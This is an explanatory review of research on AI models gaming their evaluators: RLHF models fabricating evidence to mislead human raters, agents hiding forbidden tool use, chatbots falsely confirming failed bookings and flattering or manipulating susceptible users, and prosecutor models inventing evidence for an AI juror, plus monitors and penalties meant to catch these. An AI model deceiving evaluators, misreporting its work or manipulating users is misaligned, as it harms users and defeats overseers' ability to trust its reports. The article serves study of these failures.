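| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
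| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the row, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the pattern. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049.

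### Convincing errors

Before training, the models' wrong answers were often easy to detect. In one case, a model argued at length that the first option was correct and then switched to defending the second. After training, the models consistently defended one option, supporting it with passages picked from the text or with made-up evidence. One trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with what Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

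After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their own tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1 per cent of the official tests and the trained model's passed 32.6 per cent. Evaluators found the mistake in the original model's program by reading it, because its structure was clear. They accepted the trained model's program because it passed all three tests they wrote for it.

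The trained model also avoided code that might crash at the end of a list, one of the first things evaluators looked for. Although it had no access to the evaluators' tests, rewarding it for passing two simple tests had apparently taught it to pass the kind people write in a hurry.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe. An earlier version of this method had distinguished good programs from bad ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model trained to pass simple tests may not internally represent that its program fails harder ones, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

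### Training on the true reward

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models on the true reward. The reading model earned it only by choosing the right option, and the programming model only by passing every official test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved grew much less than it had under the substitute rewards.

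This is good evidence that the substitute rewards, not reinforcement learning alone, made the errors more convincing. It also shows that approval can be a misleading measure of progress. A developer who looked only at approval would have ranked the control below the other training runs, although only the control clearly made the models more accurate.

The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task because the true reward didn't depend on the argument. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to write better explanations, and its explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators answered "not sure". The control doesn't show what would happen if a careful rater read the arguments and rewarded only the sound ones.

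### Hurried raters and shortened texts

The two models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024, so they are far behind the models of late 2026. The evaluators also worked under difficult conditions, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Those doing the reading task were wrong about four times in ten even before the training. Wen and colleagues answer that much of the feedback companies collect is hastier still, because it comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. They did not test whether more skilled evaluators would do better. The crude-looking two-test reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

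The reading experiment has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut off each text after a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. For 86 to 88 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o classified the shortened text as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the model's answer, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

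They then gave the full text to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. When they restored the shortened texts and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. It doesn't fully explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

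*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check it. But their original paper presents the training as standard practice without mentioning either choice, and a developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of the text it was being asked about would probably treat this as a bug. The reading result is better evidence about RLHF with evaluators who are cut off from the facts, like someone who scores a cleaning robot on its written report without seeing the room, than about RLHF in general.

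The programming result holds up better. The same kind of cut affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of the programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. They didn't repeat any of the human judging, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

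### Newer models without human raters

Two experiments from autumn 2026 use newer models, but neither uses rewards given by people. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, from November, trains agents that can break rules without losing reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models in October to persuade a language model acting as a juror.

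| Experiment | Source of the reward | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | A model trained on people's judgments | 35 people |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests | 10 people |
| *Mitigating Agentic Deception*, search and shopping | A rule that scores the answer or purchase | Records of tool use |
| *Mitigating Agentic Deception*, role-play | A reward model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
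| Wei and colleagues | A language model acting as a juror | A language model acting as an auditor |

Only the first two rows are direct evidence about misleading people. The others show what training does when the evaluator is a model with a known weakness, and a person might be easier or harder to fool than that model.

### Agents that use forbidden tools

The November experiment trained three small models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, on three tasks. In the search task, the agent looks up answers on the web and states its sources. It also has an "insider lookup" tool that returns the correct answer, but the instructions say the tool isn't authorised for this work. In the shopping task, the agent buys products that match a customer's request, and has access to two similarly forbidden tools. In both tasks, only the final answer or purchase affects the reward. In the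 role-play task, the agent has a private log of something it did wrong, such as leaving back doors in a client's code, and the client asks what happened.

Training for task success had its clearest effect in the search task. All three models used the forbidden lookup in less than 1 per cent of episodes before training and in more than 99 per cent after it. The paper says that deception rose to nearly 100 per cent in all three tasks, but its figures support this only for search. In the shopping task, the trained agents made about one forbidden call per purchase, fewer than before training, though they almost never succeeded without one. In the role-play, the deception score rose from 88 to 93 per cent for Gemma, but fell from 81 to 77 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 69 to 31 per cent for the larger one.

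"Deception" is also a strong word for the search result. The agents had to state their sources, and they hid the lookup in only 5 to 15 per cent of episodes. Most of the time they broke the rule openly, and the scoring rule did not take this into account. The role-play result is closer to deception in the ordinary sense. After training, the larger Qwen model usually admitted what it had done, but in 62 per cent of cases it made its motives look better than they were. Under a different training method, one model told the client that it had introduced the back doors by accident, although according to the log it had done so on purpose.

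The reward model in the role-play had access to everything, including the private log and the agent's reasoning, but still rewarded some dishonest answers. Giving an evaluator the full record is therefore not enough if the evaluator misses what matters in it.

### A monitor that trains against the agent

The remedy adds two more models. A monitor reads the full record and either reports no problem or makes an accusation, in which it must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence against it and explain the connection. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record. A second model, the verifier, then decides whether the evidence supports the accusation. The monitor earns reward for accusations that hold up and loses reward for false ones. The agent receives

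observed reward − λ × (verified deception),

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Like the inspector who checks the cleaning robot's lens, the monitor must catch enough violations for the penalty to work, and the agent may learn to evade it. The monitor is therefore trained too, with faster updates than the agent's, so that it can keep up with the agent. The paper proves that if at least one of the best ways of doing the task is honest, then with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the only stable outcome is an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The result still holds if the verifier makes moderate errors, as long as accurate reports score higher than inaccurate ones.

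With this training, none of the agents used the forbidden tools to any measurable extent. They gave correct answers without the lookup in 38 to 47 per cent of searches, compared with 16 to 33 per cent before any training. The deception score in the role-play fell to between 6 and 9 per cent. A monitor smaller than the agent worked about as well.

Both the check on quotations and the monitor's training mattered. Without the check, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using the lookup almost every time. When the monitor did not train, the larger Qwen model's deception score in the role-play reached 97 per cent, compared with 31 per cent after training for reward alone. The model had learned to get around a fixed detector, as DeepMind's block-moving agent had.

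In all three tasks, however, the record contains proof. The list of actions includes the forbidden call, and the role-play log contains an explicit description of the wrongdoing. A monitor would have much less evidence to quote against one of Wen and colleagues' tangled programs, because the failure would show up only in a test that nobody has run.

### Prosecutors and a stubborn juror

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds, it argues for conviction to a larger Qwen model playing a juror, which reports its probability of guilt after each round. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting one, regardless of the true verdict.

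After 100 training steps, the prosecutor was far more persuasive. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10 per cent probability of guilt, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The misleading strategies that increased most were inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. In the case of two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag, the prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence. The case predates surveillance video, since the court's published records end in 1913.

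The stubborn juror led the smaller model to invent more evidence. The model invented evidence in 73 per cent of trials with a neutral juror, who started at 50 per cent, and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. The number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

Bayes' rule, which the juror was told to follow, suggests a reason. To bring a neutral juror to 96 per cent, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. For a juror who starts at 10 per cent, it has to be 216 times as likely. The real evidence is the same in both cases, so the prosecutor has to make up the difference some other way. The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror who could ask to see the video would be harder to convince this way.

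Some of the invented claims may not have been lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular ones were true, the answer was sometimes yes, and more often so as training went on. Legitimate strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did nothing to discourage dishonesty, though it didn't specifically favour it.

Several remedies failed. Listing forbidden strategies in the instructions reduced their use at first, as did practice on honest examples, but most of the benefit disappeared as training continued. Models taught to recognise invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but they used misleading strategies about as often as before.

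A direct penalty for each misleading strategy worked better. Combined with the list and with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced misleading strategies per trial by 72 per cent for the smaller model and 61 per cent for the larger. The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts.

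The same Qwen model identified misleading strategies for both the penalty and the final count, so some of the improvement could come from strategies it fails to detect. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials, including some by penalised models, agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts. It is therefore unlikely that the penalised models often evaded detection, though the sample is small.

### Persuasion and the definition of tampering

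Producing a convincing wrong answer is always specification gaming, but it is tampering only if it changes the link between the facts and the evaluator's judgment in a way that the designers didn't intend. The programs that passed two simple tests and failed the rest are examples of gaming but not tampering, because the tests ran correctly but measured too little, as with the robot arm that flipped its Lego block.

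Made-up quotations are closer to tampering. An evaluator with three minutes learns about a long text partly through the passages the model quotes, so those quotations act as a sensor. Designers expect the model to choose which passages to quote but not to invent them. Like a picture taped over a camera lens, an invented passage shows the evaluator support for the answer whether or not the text contains any, and the surveillance video does the same to the juror.

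Unreadable code is a harder case. If the model could have written an equally good program more clearly, the unreadable version gives the evaluator less information for no benefit, which is close to what Emmons and colleagues call observation interference. But some correct programs are hard to read, and designers rarely say how clear a program has to be. Without an intended range, we can't tell whether the model went beyond it.

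The clearest case in these experiments is a strategy that Wei and colleagues call procedural manipulation, in which the prosecutor misstates the rules for reaching a verdict. For example, it might lower the standard of proof or require the defence to prove innocence. The evidence stays the same, but the prosecutor has changed the rule the juror uses to judge it, which is the human counterpart of rewriting a reward function.

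These problems need different remedies. More tests and more time help against gaming, because the evaluator then measures more of what the designers want. To detect invented quotations, the evaluator needs a way to check the text without relying on the model, such as a search tool. To resist procedural manipulation, the evaluator needs rules set by someone other than the model being judged, and has to know not to accept changes to them from that model.

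A change in the evaluator could also outlast the answer that caused it. If someone who has read many confident, well-formatted arguments begins to trust that style, their later judgments will be worse even when another model wrote the answers. Researchers could test for this by having evaluators judge a fixed set of answers before and after working with a trained model. Wen and colleagues did not run this test, and Wei and colleagues' juror starts each trial with no memory of the last, so it cannot show a lasting change.

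## Chatbots trained on user approval

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to decide whether an answer was right. A chatbot's users rate answers to their own questions, and they may click thumbs-up because an answer comforted or flattered them. These ratings are free to developers, which makes them attractive for training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages contain clues about what that user will approve of.

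Williams and colleagues simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

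| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | News that a booking had succeeded | To conceal failed bookings |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky, such as smoking | To play down the risks so that more users would try it |
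| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training.

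### A failed booking

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants to take their parents to the musical *Hamilton* for an anniversary. The chatbot queries the ticketing system and gets a database error. The user sees only the chat, so the chatbot's next message is their only evidence about the booking. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest report of the error gets a rating of 3 and a false confirmation gets an 8. Training then favours the false confirmation, because the user gives the rating before they can discover at the theatre that they have no booking.

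The trained chatbot often claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates what the chatbot has done and so gives it a higher score. At other times it ignored the error and asked for more details, or it raised doubts about the plan, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Raising doubts can prevent a complaint without a false claim of success, because a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to object that the booking failed.

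Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They told it that users couldn't see the booking system's responses and that hiding an error counted as deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect this.

The filter was better at recognising harm in the therapy and politics conversations, where the harm was more obvious. Even there, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. Filtering reduced harm in many cases, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

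### Targeting a small minority

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Most rewarded sound advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

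A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a susceptible user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would change its average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88,

so it has no incentive to do so. A chatbot that can tell the users apart gains 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 by encouraging only the susceptible ones. The gain is positive however small the minority is, and a developer who watches average satisfaction would hardly notice it.

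In the main experiment, the chatbot received notes about each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It could also identify these users from less obvious clues. In one variant, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour. In another, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only during the conversation. It made more mistakes in this variant, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent with the others.

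Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. The tests include nobody who resembles the susceptible users, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so the better scores could give a developer false confidence.

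These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would. The booking system failed every time, and the advice setting assumed that risky choices turned out well. A language model simulated the gullible users. Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as some small group of real users gives similar feedback. Such a group would be enough to create an incentive to manipulate, but real users give feedback only occasionally and for many reasons, so the signal might be too weak for training to pick up.

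### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has trained on real users' clicks. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

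The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's own early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no comparison that isolates the effect of the clicks.

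The account is more conclusive about why the company released the update. The results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. A model that has learned to please users tends to do well on all of these, so the trial was a poor check on a reward based on users' approval. It was like inspecting the cleaning robot's work by looking at more pictures from the camera it had covered. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

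Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people. Its flattery was widespread enough for the company to notice the problem within days. If the model had flattered only 2 per cent of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

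### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The problem extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. When people asked for general advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a personal conflict, choosing only posts whose writers the members had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

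In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. After one conversation, its users rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the model that made users less willing to repair their relationships.

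In related experiments with imagined conflicts, a reply had much the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI, so labelling a chatbot's advice as AI-generated is unlikely to protect its users.

Many of the models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, are now old, but an experiment published in October 2026 by Braeden Hall and William Hart suggests that the pattern has persisted. In the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), Lee (2026) reports that 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A popular chatbot with its default settings had nearly the same effects as the agreeable one. Lee also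 describes a simulation in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that supported delusions by 73.8 per cent, so at least some of this behaviour is easy to change.

Records of ordinary use suggest that serious cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting users' view of reality, leading them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or prompting them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of such harm, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

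The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This correlation doesn't show that training on approval caused the conversations, but it does suggest that real users sometimes give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated.

### When an AI can change the person who scores it

User approval can mislead because users make mistakes or like agreement. A deeper problem is that an AI may be able to change what a person wants, so that the person sincerely approves of something they would once have rejected. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

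Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function, R(s, a), which scores action a in situation s. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions,

R_θ(s, a),

where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation. The same action may therefore get one score from the person before the change and another score afterwards, and designers have to decide which scores count.

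In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and returns to his original state of mind if it does nothing.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

One plausible objective is to satisfy Bob as he is at each moment. If θₜ is his state of mind at step t, the AI maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ). Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800. Doing nothing earns 10 × 10 = 100. The AI therefore maximises this objective by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even over only three steps (100 against 30).

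Another plausible objective is to respect what Bob wanted at the start, by maximising the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ). Under this objective, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps earns −1,000 and doing nothing still earns 100, so the AI should do nothing.

Most people would prefer the second recommendation, but the reason isn't in the scores. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer has to decide whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would think the nudge was right, and others would call it paternalistic. Anyone who wants the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs information that isn't in the scores.

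### Why initial preferences aren't enough

An AI scored by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by altering the person's later scores, because it will never use them. But it can still have a reason to bring about something the person initially wants, even if getting it will change them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that scores every step by Derek's initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek would score each step at −10.

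The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect, and the assistant would do the same if his preferences stayed fixed. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify incentives to control something as a means to reward, and by that standard the assistant has no incentive to change Derek's preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

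An AI that serves a user's initial preferences can also trap the user in them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, then by that standard the AI should keep showing him conspiracy theories, and draw him back in if he loses interest on his own.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Preferences used for scoring | Main problem |
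|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Those the person had at the start | Can trap Bob, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still change them |
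| Those at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI with little it can do |
| Those at the current step, ignoring the future | Can favour quick rewards with later costs |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and Derek's problem can remain |
| Every set the person might have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

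They suggest that standard RLHF is closest to scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may already have influenced them.

The comparison is also relevant to OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait that pleases a user briefly but makes them trust later recommendations less. A system that considers only the next click will recommend it, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. The same applies to a false booking confirmation, which the user will eventually discover. With Bob, however, the influence becomes worthwhile because the system looks further ahead. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should therefore discourage tricks that users come to resent, but it could encourage changes that they come to endorse.

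### Changing beliefs and changing wants

The user with the false booking confirmation still wants to see *Hamilton*, but has a false belief about the tickets. Designers could correct the rating by asking how the user would have rated the chatbot knowing about the error. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring by correct beliefs as an option. This is difficult because someone has to know the facts, but it is clear what the corrected rating should mean.

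Derek can't be corrected in this way, because he may understand his situation well both before and after he becomes a poet. Bob's case could be either kind. The AI has mainly changed his beliefs if he would lose interest in conspiracy theories on learning that they were false, but it has also changed his tastes if he would still enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues put beliefs and preferences together in θ because current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate them. They think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when only their beliefs had.

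Williams and colleagues call what their chatbots did "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a user's preferences or values. But if tampering includes corrupting what an evaluator observes, the false booking confirmation also counts as tampering, because the chat is the user's only view of the booking. Agreeing with a user's politics doesn't count if it only exploits the user's existing liking for agreement.

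Cheng and colleagues' experiment mainly concerns beliefs, since participants became surer that they were right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring changes in what people want. The study had 1,364 participants. For three weeks, they discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group that used none.

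People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one weakened this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This shift was linked to feeling understood, not to feeling more certain. Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic AI.

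These effects are small, and they don't prove that the AI changed anyone's underlying preferences. Participants may have wanted to feel understood all along and correctly learned that the AI could easily give them that feeling. The researchers also instructed the AI to be sycophantic, so the study doesn't show that training on approval would lead a model to find and use this effect. But if a developer rewarded a model whenever users came back for more advice, that training would reinforce whatever made users prefer the model to their friends.

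## AI judges and reward models as the observer

An AI judge works much faster than people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about research at Google DeepMind, point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which makes fast human judgments impractical. An AI judge also usually stays the same throughout training, unlike a chatbot's user, who may change over weeks of conversation. A fixed judge repeats its mistakes, and training reinforces the answers that exploit them.

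Researchers often study this with mathematics problems, because they can compare the judge's scores with the correct answers.

### Stray brackets and fluent mistakes

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The judge, another Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the problem, the correct answer, and the trained model's reasoning and response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5.

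The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The trained model had learned to fill its answers with stray brackets and new HTML tags. The judge was given the correct answer, so missing information can't explain its mistakes.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers move away from those of the starting model. This discourages strange formatting, but it also discourages new and better ways of solving problems. Ackermann and colleagues instead use gradient regularisation, which maximises

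J − γ‖∇J‖².

Here J is the average score from the judge, its gradient ∇J measures how quickly that score changes when the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that a trick often depends on exact formatting, so a small change to the model loses the reward. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so it should still earn the reward after such a change. Penalising steep gradients therefore steers training away from the tricks.

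| Training | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularisation, the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularisation prevented this, but both models still did worse than models trained with a rule that checks the answer. The method also assumes that the judge's errors are narrow. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour wrong answers if the judge accepts a broad range of them, though they did not see this happen.

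Fluent wrong answers may form such a range. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the same kind of school problems but did not show the judge the correct answers. Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and trained model, and none gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on held-out problems. The judge accepted more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded the acceptance rate. In one, acceptance rose from 68 to 100 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 per cent.

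The accepted mistakes looked like ordinary solutions. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted the answer.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. It is less clear what determines how quickly training finds a judge's weaknesses. In one planned comparison, training found them 3.5 times sooner in the judge with the larger capability advantage over the model it scored, although a larger advantage might be expected to make a judge last longer. Twelve combinations were too few for Wang to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its advantage.

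### Errors that fool several judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model write answers, judge them itself and train on the ones it preferred. Zhou kept the model from writing out its reasoning, which held its accuracy at about 20 per cent throughout, but training raised the share of its own answers that it passed from 72 to 94 per cent. When a panel of judges from three model families had to agree unanimously to pass an answer, it still passed 55 per cent of the wrong ones.

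The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy has an upper limit. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

A model that is right 20 per cent of the time can therefore appear to its developers up to 80 percentage points more accurate than it is, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84 per cent of the time, so the limit was 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. Judges can be misled most on tasks that the trained model usually gets wrong.

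Zhou found that the same judge did much better when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. It then accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when it was told to work the problem out again while looking at the proposed answer. A judge that follows this procedure accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can match the answers exactly, so it would not work for an essay.

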